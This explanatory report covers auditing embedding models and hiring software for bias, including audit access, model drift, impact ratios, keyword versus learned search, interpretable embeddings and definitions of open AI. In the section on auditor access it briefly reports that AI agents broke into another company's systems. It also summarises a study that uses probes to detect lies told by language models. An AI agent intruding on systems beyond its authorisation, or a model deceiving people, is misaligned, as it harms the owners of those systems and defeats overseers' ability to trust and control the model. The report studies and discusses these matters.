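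Auditors can still learn things from records that tests don't show. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's researchers later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had seen the ranking formula could have questioned that weighting at the start. Similarly, someone who knew that ManpowerGroup had trained its matcher on candidates' past progress would know to ask which candidates had tended to progress.

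The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always sufficient. Auditors mostly need outputs to check a claim about average outcomes for two groups, but they need more to check one about rare failures or their causes. Cen and Alur do go too far when they describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. Yan and Zhang's example shows how the two can differ, and Cen and Alur list manipulation among the unsolved problems.

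Auditors who work inside a company's offices still need to query its models. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they lacked the minimum access that Cen and Alur say an audit needs.

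### Trading access for data and computing

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far one resource can replace another. They simulated an auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which receives information from the audited model and produces a verdict. They varied the probe's size, how much of the model it had access to and how many queries it received.

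In the first experiment, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs and three hidden layers, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which already contain everything the auditor needs.

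In the second experiment, a dishonest developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. The team chose a substitute as close as possible to the real query, with similar confidence but the opposite prediction. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it received. Averaged over all the query budgets, the AUC rose by 0.08 when the probe also saw the raw score, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, by almost nothing with the middle one and by 0.05 with the first. The first layer probably helped because it retains the most information about the input.

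Access to internals was therefore decisive in this experiment, but it raised the average AUC to only about 0.69. An auditor who relied on such a probe would still often accuse honest developers or miss dishonest ones, although that average includes some very small budgets.

The classifiers in these two experiments were small and used synthetic data, so the numbers can't be applied to an embedding model with hundreds of millions of weights. The reasoning about averages carries over better, and it suggests that an auditor comparing shortlisting rates should ask for more cases before asking for the weights. False answers may also be easier to catch from an embedding service than from a yes-or-no website, because a vector holds much more information about the input, but the study didn't test this.

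A third experiment used four large language models and tested how well the probe detected lies. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, it reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Combining hidden-layer access with 3,000 transcripts raised the AUC to 0.98. But looking inside a model helps most when the auditor already has good examples of what to look for. On kinds of lies that were absent from its training data, a probe with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, and additional access made it worse on some of them.

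### How long an audit result lasts

A company can change a model without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. The audited systems were large language models acting as a venture capital fund. Each read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and in the gender and origin suggested by their names.

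Only one of the four models tested in 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. It received the same 5,400 prompts both times. In 2025, it gave more money to founders from elite universities (effect size 0.47), and more to founders with French names than to those with White American names (0.30). In 2026, these effect sizes were 0.37 and 0.00. A joint test of nine such effects found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

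This is good evidence that something changed, but weak evidence of what. In Facchini's stricter tests, the sample is the 36 founder names rather than the thousands of calls, and no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed how it ran the same one. The 2025 software didn't record which model answered, so the evidence for which model it was comes from the code that sent the requests.

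In a repeat test five weeks later, the elite-university effect barely changed for the OpenAI model, from 0.37 to 0.38, but it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose name and settings were the same. One repeat per model is too few to tell how much of this is ordinary variation between runs. An auditor who wants to detect change would do well to run the first audit twice to estimate that variation.

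Some findings did last. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. But the old audit could still badly mislead a customer who moved to a newer model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. Someone who rechecked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

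Providers decide when such changes happen. Facchini found that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model, and that stated notice periods before a model's withdrawal ranged from nothing to six months. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the provider gave three months instead of six, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this in its changelog. Researchers have started to allow for such changes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, a 2026 study of simulated opinion polls, reports the date of every batch of queries because a model's name can later refer to an updated version.

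### Embedding services and downloaded weights

Facchini studied language models, and embedding services may well be more stable. A customer who has stored a million CV vectors needs to embed new queries with the same model, because vectors from different models generally aren't comparable. Replacing the model without notice would ruin the customer's search results, and the customer would probably complain. Providers therefore have a strong commercial reason to release new embedding models under new names, but this doesn't guarantee that they will, and customers might not notice small adjustments.

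Changes to an embedding model are also easier to detect than changes to a language model. A language model's answers can vary from one call to the next, which is one reason Facchini needed thousands of them, while an embedding model returns nearly the same vector each time. An auditor could embed 10,000 texts on the day of the audit, save the vectors, and resend a random 100 of the texts every month. Rounding on different hardware can cause tiny differences, so the auditor should first send the same texts twice on one day to see how large those are. Any bigger difference means the service has changed and the audit may be out of date. The auditor would then have to repeat the original tests to find out whether the bias has grown or shrunk.

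A provider can't change a downloaded copy of a model, so Facchini's study covers only models that a provider runs. Anyone who has the file for EmbeddingGemma 2 can keep it, rerun an old audit on it in five years and inspect its internals. An audit report can include the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which an employer can use to confirm that its copy is the audited one. This also prevents the manipulation in Yan and Zhang's example, provided the employer keeps using that file.

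Even with open weights, an auditor may be unable to trace an odd association to its origin, because EmbeddingGemma 2 comes without its training data or the larger model it imitated. An employer might also train the model further on its own hiring records, shorten the vectors to save storage, or switch to a different language model for rewriting CVs before they reach the embedding model. Any of these changes could alter a shortlist, but only further training would change the model file's checksum.

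## What published documents and required audits tell users

A small company that wants to search CVs is unlikely to commission an audit. It will probably choose an embedding model based on the provider's documentation and a public leaderboard, or buy hiring software whose maker publishes an audit because a law requires it. The documentation and the leaderboard cover performance in detail but contain very little about how models treat different groups.

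### Bias tests in providers' documents

An older OpenAI guide, preserved in an archived copy, does report bias tests. OpenAI ran seven tests from two benchmarks. SEAT is May and colleagues' sentence version of the association test, and Winogender is a set of sentences for checking whether software links pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. OpenAI found that its models associated European American names with positive sentiment more strongly than African American names, and associated negative stereotypes with Black women.

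OpenAI warned that these tests covered a very small slice of possible bias and might not apply to a customer's own use, and it recommended that customers run their own tests. But the guide gives no scores, so a customer couldn't tell whether the effects were large. It also doesn't specify which of OpenAI's 17 embedding models at the time showed them. The same part of the guide gives August 2020 as the models' knowledge cutoff, which fits only the first generation. The tests may therefore predate text-embedding-ada-002, the model the guide recommended for nearly all purposes.

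OpenAI's later documents contain less about bias. OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022), which announced text-embedding-ada-002, reports no bias test and refers readers to the guide for limitations and risks. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduces two newer models with performance scores but no warning about bias. The old guide had warnings about social bias and recent events. Its successor, OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, has no section on risks and keeps only the warning about recent events, in an answer to a frequently asked question. The lack of a warning about bias is not evidence that the newer models are less biased.

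Google's documents don't report a bias test either. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card*, a short document describing the model's training, performance and intended uses, covers the first EmbeddingGemma, which users downloaded about 2.6 million times in one month of 2026. The card lists the perpetuation of biases under "Risks identified and mitigations", and as mitigation it encourages continuous monitoring and exploring ways to remove bias. A user who follows this advice has no published result to compare their own results with. The technical report on Gemini Embedding 2, by Shanbhogue and colleagues, has no test of social bias and no section on limitations.

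The same is true of *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. However, its account of the training data would give an auditor a starting point. A language model wrote about 150 million of the training pairs. For each passage, the team's software found five candidate characters in a library of personas. The language model then picked the one most likely to be interested in the passage and wrote a query from that character's point of view. If it usually picked women for passages about childcare and men for passages about engines, the queries could carry that stereotype into the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues don't examine this, but they print most of their instructions, so an auditor could repeat the step on a sample of passages and count how often the model picked women and men for each topic.

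Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks*, an older documentation page, gave the bluntest warning: "it is dangerous to use embeddings in CV ranking systems". Cohere based this on known gender biases, citing a 2019 study. The warning would have been more useful to a recruiter than a page of benchmark scores.

### What the leaderboard measures

Most of these documents report results on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which has a public leaderboard. Buyers' guides depend on it too. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), for instance, reports its own tests of six models but relies on MTEB's scores for a much larger pool.

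MTEB measures how useful a model's vectors are for tasks such as finding the passage that answers a question, sorting news articles by topic and matching sentences with their translations. *MMTEB* (2025) extends it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. A model's headline score on the multilingual leaderboard is its average across 131 of these tasks. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 69.9, and the largest Qwen3 model 70.58.

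None of the tasks in the multilingual version tests for bias between groups. Shanbhogue and colleagues list their model's result on each task, but a few task names could mislead readers. "MultiHateClassification", on which the model scored 79.31, tests whether its vectors help software recognise hate speech. A filter could do well on this and still wrongly flag one group's posts far more often than another's. "AmazonCounterfactualClassification" tests whether they help it recognise sentences in product reviews such as "I wish it came in blue", and is not a swap test, although the name sounds like one.

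The list is more useful to someone worried about how well a model handles different languages. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 97.98 on sorting news articles in Nepali and 46.16 in isiZulu. The two tests use different articles and topics, so the gap doesn't measure bias against isiZulu, but a South African company would have good reason to run its own test. Belebele would allow a fairer comparison because it has the same questions in over 100 languages, but the report gives only one overall score for it (93.81).

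*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) tested whether a model's place on the leaderboard was related to its bias. Uriot put each of 48 occupations into a short text about a person's profession and checked whether the text's vector lay closer to a list of female words or a list of male words. A model's score was the share of occupations it placed on the stereotyped side, such as "nurse" nearer the female words and "plumber" nearer the male words. Uriot ran similar tests for age and wealth.

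Thirteen of the 19 models were on the leaderboard, and the higher-ranked ones tended to show more bias, with a correlation of 0.77. A second measure, based on projecting words onto a direction such as gender, gave a correlation of 0.79. For gender, the eight highest-ranked models put about 94% to 98% of the occupations on the stereotyped side.

With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The models also fall into two clusters, with nine ranked 3rd to 54th and four ranked 116th to 134th, so the result provides little information about differences among the best models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and were tested in English.

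A low score on this test isn't necessarily a good sign either. Eighteen of the 48 occupations were stereotypically female, so a model that placed every occupation nearer the female words would score 18 ÷ 48, or about 0.38. Four of the six models without a leaderboard place scored exactly that for gender. Uriot suggests that such models fail to capture subtle relationships, which seems right. A model that represents meaning well probably also picks up that most nurses are women. Choosing a lower-ranked model would therefore be a poor way to avoid bias, since it might just be worse at representing meaning in general.

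Uriot also tried adding "This person's gender is unknown" to the text. This often moved occupations towards the female words instead of balancing them, so an instruction to be neutral may not work.

### What New York requires an audit to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The central calculation is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool shortlists 160 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women:

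- Selection rate for men: 160 ÷ 400 = 40%
- Selection rate for women: 90 ÷ 300 = 30%
- Impact ratio for women: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

This is below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the scoring rate, which is the share of people in each group who score above the median. The auditor must calculate it by gender, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

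Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) is a detailed example. Eightfold sells software that rates how well a candidate fits a job, from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. The audit covered ratings from January 2024 to December 2025. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited them and gave the product a pass. Some of the results were:

| Group | Assessments | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
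|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.4 million | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13.4 million | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic or Latina women | 1.2 million | 70.5% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 1.2 million | 66.4% | 0.941 |
| Asian men | 2.7 million | 64.1% | 0.910 |
| Black men | 0.8 million | 62.7% | 0.890 |
| White men | 2.3 million | 62.2% | 0.882 |
| Asian women | 1.6 million | 62.1% | 0.880 |

These are ratings of real applicants, in far greater numbers than any researcher's swap test, and they measure the output that employers see. The results for combined sex and race groups are also useful. Women scored higher than men overall, and Eightfold says in its commentary that they did in every racial group, but its figures show Asian women two points below Asian men. If Asian women had reached the top group's rate, about 138,000 more of their assessments would have counted as high-scoring. The shortfall doesn't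 prove unfairness, because the audit doesn't measure applicants' qualifications.

### How far the ratios can be trusted

With millions of assessments, random error is tiny. The larger uncertainties come from who is missing and how the audit counts.

Eightfold left out 75.0 million records because it didn't know the candidate's gender, so the gender figures cover about 24% of the records. The race and ethnicity figures cover about 15%. As in the pymetrics study, the missing data could make the results too high or too low.

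Ties at the median can also change the impact ratio. Eightfold counts everyone at or above the median, and with only 11 possible ratings, many candidates probably score exactly the median. This would help explain why every group's rate is above 60%. Suppose 40% of women score above the median and 22% exactly at it, while 30% of men score above it and 31% at it. If the auditor counts ties, the men's impact ratio is 61 ÷ 62, or 0.98. Without ties, it is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Publishing the number of people at each star rating would let readers check both ratios.

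The published figures also combine all jobs and employers, a practice that hid adverse impact at individual positions in the pymetrics study. Pooling can even reverse the direction of a gap if men and women apply for different jobs. In this invented example, the figures are people who score at or above the overall median:

| Job | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 525 of 700 (75%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
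| Engineering | 105 of 300 (35%) | 315 of 700 (45%) |
| Both together | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) |

Women could be ten points behind men in each job but six points ahead overall if a larger share of them applied for the job in which most people score well. Nothing in Eightfold's results shows that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the published totals.

### What the audit leaves out about the embedding

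Eightfold's page doesn't mention embeddings, so an employer can't learn from it whether the product contains an embedding model, which one, or whether Eightfold replaced it during the two years the data covers. Even if the product contains one, the ratios measure the whole system, so someone who wanted to use the same embedding model elsewhere would learn very little from a pass.

The ratios could also miss a strong response to names if rises and falls within a group cancelled each other out. Eightfold points out that its model receives no demographic information, but a CV can reveal gender even without a name or pronoun. The published ratios don't cover age, disability or the language of the CV.

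Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. The audit doesn't establish whether the New York law covers the product. As with any audit, its results may not hold for later versions of the software.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk. According to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), the main duties include conformity assessments, which check a system against the Act's requirements, and, for some organisations that use such systems, assessments of the effect on people's fundamental rights. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that by August 2026 a political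 agreement had postponed the duties while officials completed standards and guidance. Employers therefore can't yet rely on the Act for better documentation.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit can also start too late, after someone has chosen what the software should predict. In the US healthcare software that predicted cost instead of need, a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why any stand-in measure represents the real goal. The maker of a CV matcher trained on past hiring would have to explain why candidates who progressed are a good guide to who is suitable, which can't be established from an impact ratio or a leaderboard score.

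## Which search and matching software users can inspect

An employer that learns little from a provider's documents or a required audit could instead choose software that it can inspect. Users can inspect software if they can explain why it gave a particular output and predict what a change would do. With such software, a recruiter can tell a rejected applicant which parts of the CV lowered its score and whether a different job title would have helped.

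Permission to run, copy or modify software is separate from the ability to understand how it works. Anyone can download EmbeddingGemma 2 and alter its weights, but nobody can tell by reading a weight what altering it would do. Conversely, a company might show an auditor a two-page scoring rule under an agreement that forbids copying it, and the auditor could then explain every score but have no right to reuse the rule.

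### The case for avoiding embeddings

The argument is that people are entitled to inspect software they depend on, and that publishing an embedding model's weights doesn't explain the model's behaviour. On this view, organisations should prefer search rules that a person can read.

The idea that users are entitled to inspect software comes from the free-software movement, whose definition, quoted by the news site FOSS Force, includes "the freedom to study how the program works". That freedom belongs to whoever runs the program, which in recruitment is the employer. But the applicant has the most at stake, and needs an explanation more than a copy of the code. The case for a right to inspect software is strong when the software affects someone's job and fairly weak when it sorts holiday photos.

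The point about weights is mostly right. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on a draft machine-learning policy for the Debian operating system, calls models "hard or impossible to directly analyze". Specialists can trace some effects of a name through a network, but this takes a lot of work and gives only a partial account.

Faults are easier to trace and fix in readable rules than in embedding models. This is a better reason to prefer readable rules than the incomplete testing of embeddings, which would also be a reason to reject most software. Nobody has tested a web browser on every possible page, and few people have read all its millions of lines of code. But when a browser draws a page wrongly, a programmer can follow the steps to the faulty line, change it, and usually work out what else depends on it. The usual remedy for an embedding model is more training, which can move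 the vectors of texts that had nothing to do with the fault. The difference is one of degree, since bugs in ordinary programs can also survive for years.

Readable rules can be biased, too. The rule "Subtract five points for each employment gap longer than six months" penalises people who left work to care for children, most of whom are women. Someone who reads the rule can object to it before it affects anyone, but the employer needs data on applicants to find out how many women would lose a place.

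### A keyword score worked by hand

BM25 is the standard formula for keyword search. For each word in the query, it calculates

IDF × f × 2.2 ÷ (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L ÷ average L))

and adds up the results. Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length in words. The constants are common settings that a user can change. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of the N documents contain the word, then

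IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

Suppose a recruiter searches 1,000 very short CVs, averaging ten words, for "payroll administrator". "Payroll" occurs in 50 of them, so its IDF is 2.99. "Administrator" occurs in 160, so its IDF is 1.83. Two of the CVs read:

- **CV A:** Payroll administrator at a hotel group. Ran payroll every month.
- **CV B:** School administrator. Ordered supplies, kept attendance records and covered for the payroll officer twice.

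| | CV A (10 words) | CV B (14 words) |
|---|---|---|
| "payroll" | 2.99 × 1.375 = 4.11 | 2.99 × 0.859 = 2.57 |
| "administrator" | 1.83 × 1 = 1.83 | 1.83 × 0.859 = 1.57 |
| Score | 5.94 | 4.14 |

CV A scores 1.80 points higher than CV B, with 1.54 points coming from "payroll" and 0.26 from "administrator". The recruiter can explain the whole difference to the person who wrote CV B. Unlike the token-level breakdown of a ColBERTv2 score, this breakdown does not depend on a neural network.

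The recruiter can also use the formula to predict the effect of changing a name. If both CVs had a name at the top, changing "Emily Walsh" to "Lakisha Washington" couldn't alter either score, because both names have two words and neither contains a word from the query. The same is true of every other two-word name without a query word in it, and the recruiter can establish this without running any tests.

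Users can find the exceptions just by reading the formula. A search for "baker" raises the scores of people called Baker. Names with more words lower the score because the formula marks down longer documents. One extra word would lower CV A's score from 5.94 to 5.75, so someone with two surnames would score slightly lower than someone with one. In a 500-word CV the loss would be under 0.1%, and the recruiter could remove it by leaving names out of the searched text.

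The GDELT Project's *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search* claims that a keyword search for "ceo" has no gender or racial bias. The project, which monitors world news, took six short passages about a chief executive and made a male and a female version of each by changing only the pronouns. In the embedding model it tested, the male version was closer to "ceo" every time, by 0.010 to 0.023. All six pairs would favor the same gender by chance one time in 32, and the test used only one query. A keyword search would have scored both versions of each passage equally, so the claim is correct for this test.

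It's too broad as a general claim, though. Another passage from the project describes a startup's founder as either "a white man" or "an African American man". The second version is one word longer, so BM25 would score it roughly 2% lower for the query "startup" in a collection of passages of similar length. A search for "chairman" also misses pages that say "chairwoman".

The GDELT Project's *Debiasing Semantic & Generative Search Results* argues that keyword search gives users control because they choose the keywords, while an embedding model imposes one learned definition on everyone. This is a good argument, but someone who types "chairman" may not notice that the results leave out people described as "chairwoman" or "chair".

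### What keyword search misses

Suppose a third CV reads "Wages clerk at a hospital. Paid 400 staff each month." It scores zero for "payroll administrator" because it contains neither word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a search for "car" fails to find "automobile".

The recruiter can see immediately why the clerk scored zero, and can tell the software to treat "wages" as a synonym of "payroll". The recruiter can also predict the side effects, such as extra points for a union official who "negotiated wages". But somebody has to think of each synonym, and until they do, applicants who describe their work in unfamiliar terms, perhaps because they trained abroad, will score lower than they should. A fully readable rule can therefore put a group at a disadvantage that an embedding model might have avoided.

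Software can also add the missing words. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. It used mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if its first relevant result is in first place, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on, with nothing if it is below tenth.

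| Method | What the software adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | Words from the top results of a first search | 0.194 |
| BM25 with Query2Doc | A passage that a language model writes in response to the query | 0.231 |
| BM25 with DocT5Query | Questions that each document might answer, written by a language model | 0.275 |
| SPLADE-v2 | Learned weights for words, including absent ones | 0.340 |
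| SPLADE-v3 | The same, with newer training | 0.403 |

The comparison includes no dense model, but dense models from 2021, when SPLADE-v2 came out, typically also scored in the 0.30s on these questions. Using words in place of unlabelled numbers therefore did not obviously make SPLADE less accurate.

DocT5Query is worth considering for small organisations, even though it scores lower, because the questions it adds to documents are ordinary text. Someone with 2,000 documents could read all the added questions and delete the bad ones, and BM25 would still calculate the match scores.

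Learned methods can also do badly on unfamiliar material. When Polyakov and colleagues trained a version of SPLADE-v2 on a different set of questions, it scored 0.187 on MS MARCO, slightly below the weakest BM25 method.

### Learned weights for words

SPLADE, a form of learned sparse retrieval, uses a transformer to give each text a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. The network first calculates how strongly each token in the text relates to each vocabulary entry. The software then replaces negative values with zero, compresses the rest with a logarithm, and keeps the highest value for each entry across all tokens. A penalty during training pushes most weights to zero. To score a document, the software multiplies the query's weight for each entry by the document's weight and adds up the products.

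Here are some invented weights for the hospital clerk:

| Word | Weight in the query | Weight in the CV | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| payroll | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| wages | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| clerk | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| administrator | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The clerk now scores 3.29 instead of zero. The recruiter can see that "payroll" contributed most, although the word isn't in the CV, but not why the network gave it a weight of 0.8. It's also impossible to predict what effect a new name would have, because the network processes the whole CV before setting any weight.

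Some weights make no sense to a reader. Polyakov and colleagues describe an earlier finding that SPLADE-v2 expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with "is" (weight 70), a comma (68) and "the" (56). Their own list of words with the least apparent connection to the text includes first names such as "edmund", "janet" and "mira". In an informal check, "Pedro" seemed to stand for topics related to Latin America. An auditor who found "Pedro" in a query's expansion could easily take it for a preference about people when it stands for a topic, or make the opposite mistake.

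In SPLADE-v3, deleting many of these words hurt results on MS MARCO more than deleting the same number of random expansion words. On most other collections, it made no more difference than random deletion, or slightly less. A stricter penalty on each text reduced the problem a little and barely lowered accuracy (0.338, against 0.342 for the team's own copy of SPLADE-v2). Polyakov and colleagues conclude that such models aren't interpretable by design, although their developers often claim they are, and the examples support this conclusion.

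### Embeddings made of questions

Another approach gives each number in a vector a plain meaning from the start. Benara, Singh and colleagues used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each text, such as "Does the input mention time?" (*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, 2024). Each answer becomes a 1 or a 0 in the vector. If two CVs are similar, a user can list the questions that have the same answer for both.

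Benara and colleagues tested this on a small search task with 5,210 documents and 2,000 questions. The method's mean reciprocal rank was 0.45, far below BM25's 0.77. Combining the method with BM25 gave 0.80. Scores on MS MARCO's full collection are lower partly because there are many more wrong documents to choose from. The method also takes a lot of computation, since asking 2,000 questions about each document requires more than 10 million answers. For their main application, predicting brain activity, they trained a smaller model to give all the answers at once, and 88.5% of its answers matched the original model's.

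*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) reduces the resources the method needs and chooses questions that separate groups of similar texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, by Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), describes that framework's quality as comparable to that of ordinary embeddings, but the framework needs 16,419 questions, more than anyone will read. Oda and colleagues arranged questions in four levels, from 213 broad ones at the top to 13,914 specific ones at the bottom. The bottom level performed about as well as the earlier framework. The third level performed only slightly worse, with far fewer questions to read (3,462).

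To further shorten its explanations of matches, their software replaces specific questions with broader ones. This can change the meaning. In one example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" The team measured reading effort by counting questions but didn't test whether people understood the explanations.

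A bigger problem is that small trained models predict the answers from a vector produced by a conventional embedding model. If a name in the text changes the vector, it can also change the answer to "Does the text describe professional experience?", and the user will see only the new answer. The system performed best when it counted any predicted probability above 30% as a "yes", so some of the "yes" answers a user reads have a predicted probability below 50%.

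*LDIR* (2025) offers a more compact alternative, in which each number measures how closely a text is related to a particular passage. Users can read these passages, but the relatedness scores still come from a trained model.

### Finding features in existing embeddings

A sparse autoencoder leaves the embedding model alone and tries to explain its vectors. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list:

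vector ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

where most of the weights a are zero. Researchers then look at the texts with the highest weights for a feature and give it a label, such as "hospital work". They can calculate how much each feature adds to a similarity score, and change a weight to see what happens to the ranking. The method needs only vectors, so a customer of an online service could use it without seeing the model's weights.

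In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts and used the features to steer searches. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024), Kang, Wang and Xiong found that both the features and the rebuilt vectors were nearly as accurate for search as the original dense vectors. Of all the methods here, this one has the most direct evidence that embeddings can be made readable without losing much accuracy.

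The feature labels are less well established than the accuracy. A feature that is strong in texts about nursing may also be strong in texts about women, and the label "nursing" would hide that. The rebuilt vector also loses some information, and even a small loss can matter when candidates' scores are close.

Two 2026 papers combine these ideas. *Latent Terms* reports that dense search models contain vocabularies that are easy to extract and ready to use with BM25. *From Tokens to Concepts* replaces SPLADE's word list with concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which can greatly reduce the number of non-zero weights per document in multilingual search. Both methods are less readable than keyword search because they replace words with learned units that someone still has to interpret.

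| Method | What a user can read | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Every step of the score | Nothing in the score itself |
| SPLADE | The contribution of each word | Why a word got its weight |
| Yes-or-no questions | The questions and answers | Why an answer was "yes" |
| Sparse autoencoder | The contribution of each labelled feature | Whether the label is right, and what the features omit |
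| Dense embedding | The final similarity | What any number in the vector means |

### What weights, data and code reveal

Publishing more of a model's ingredients lets users check more, but different ingredients answer different questions.

| What the developer publishes | What a user can check | What a user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with code to run them | How the model scores any text; whether the version has changed | Which training examples caused an effect |
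| Training data | Whose CVs, languages and occupations it includes | How the finished model behaves |
| Training code | How the developer filtered the data and defined the loss | What a different choice would have done |
| All of these | Whether an effect disappears after retraining without certain data | What each number means |

The last row describes the embedding models that are most open to inspection. If users suspect that past hiring outcomes taught a model to mark down certain names, they can remove those outcomes from the training data, train the model again and repeat the name test. They would need several training runs because the random starting weights can affect the result, and few small organisations could afford even one at the scale of current models. In practice, most employers will get more use from fixed weights they can test than from the training data.

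### The dispute over open and free AI

Organisations that define open software disagree about whether developers must publish training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but not the data itself. This leaves a gap for anyone investigating bias, because two systems can be equivalent on most tasks and still treat the same name differently, so rebuilding a similar system may not explain what the original does.

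The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the four freedoms that define free software, sets a higher standard. Its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), reported a preliminary view that a free machine-learning application needs free training data as well as free software. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), Kooyman and Siewicz added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. They called their criteria a work in progress and left open whether using a model without available training data can be morally justifiable.

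In April 2026 the foundation said that "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid certain harmful uses, are unethical and nonfree. It objected partly because they don't require developers to supply complete training inputs, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. After a copyright settlement, it also asked Anthropic for training inputs and model weights instead of money, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*.

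Developers of Debian, a free operating system built largely by volunteers, came close to voting on a proposal to keep models out of the main part of the system if they come without their original training data or program, even under a free licence (*General Resolution*, 2025). Other developers drafted alternatives. *Re: Draft: Proposal Alternative* (2025), a message on the project's mailing list, quotes a comparison of two of them. One relied on information about the data, and the other on whether people could in practice modify the model. The proposer withdrew the original proposal in May 2025, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote". Allbery (2025), in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed and admitted that he had not thought the matter through as thoroughly as he had believed.

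In August 2026, Debian voted for "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools in work on Debian and holds contributors responsible for what they submit (*General Resolution*, 2026). The vote doesn't settle whether a model without its training data counts as free software.

Governments have meanwhile tried to make the labels clearer. In May 2026, ministers from the G7 countries approved a non-binding document, the G7's vision on AI openness (2026), with four tiers:

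- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** weights, training code, code to run the model and all training data, under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that the developer may describe data that it legally or technically can't share.
- **Open Weights AI:** weights and code to run the model, under an open-source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** the same, under a licence that restricts use.

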